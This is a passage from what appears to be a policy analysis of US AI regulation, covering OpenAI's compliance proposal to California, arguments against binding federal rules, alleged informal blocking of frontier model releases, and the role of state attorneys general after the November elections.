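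OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This would have let a developer replace an enforceable state duty with an agreement that carried no penalty.

### The case against binding federal rules

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that society becomes safer when many people can use AI and learn to cope with it. They compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads and seat belt laws rather than a ban on driving, though seat belt laws were themselves binding rules. On this view, a regulator that holds back models may delay defences as well as dangers. The argument has some force for hacking, since companies can use a new model to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does, but less for the summer's incidents, which happened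 during testing.

A second argument is that Congress would be locking in standards before anyone knows what good ones look like. A bad state law affects one state and others can learn from it, while a bad federal law could last for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation partly accepts this argument. Its whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, though nine years is still a long time in AI.

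Federal power can also be arbitrary. The group claims that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" in 2026. If so, American developers already faced something like a licensing system, without published standards or a clear way to appeal. This is a reason to write the criteria down, since the informal pressure exists whether or not Congress acts. Opponents of regulation could also cite it as a reason to distrust any federal regulator, though that argument is weaker.

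State officials worry more about losing their own powers. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general that urged Congress in September to regulate large AI developers, but he has also warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, because it has been deadlocked on AI and data protection for years. A federal agency's priorities can change with each president, but a state attorney general can still sue when they do. However, a developer questioned by several enforcers may tell each of them only what it is willing to tell the strictest one.

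The November elections hadn't changed any of this by early December. The new Democratic majorities in Congress don't take their seats until January 2027, and President Trump can veto what they pass. The elections may affect state laws sooner, because a developer that had expected Congress to override SB 53 now has more reason to plan for years of dealing with California's attorney general. In Scholz's model, that expectation makes cooperation more worthwhile.
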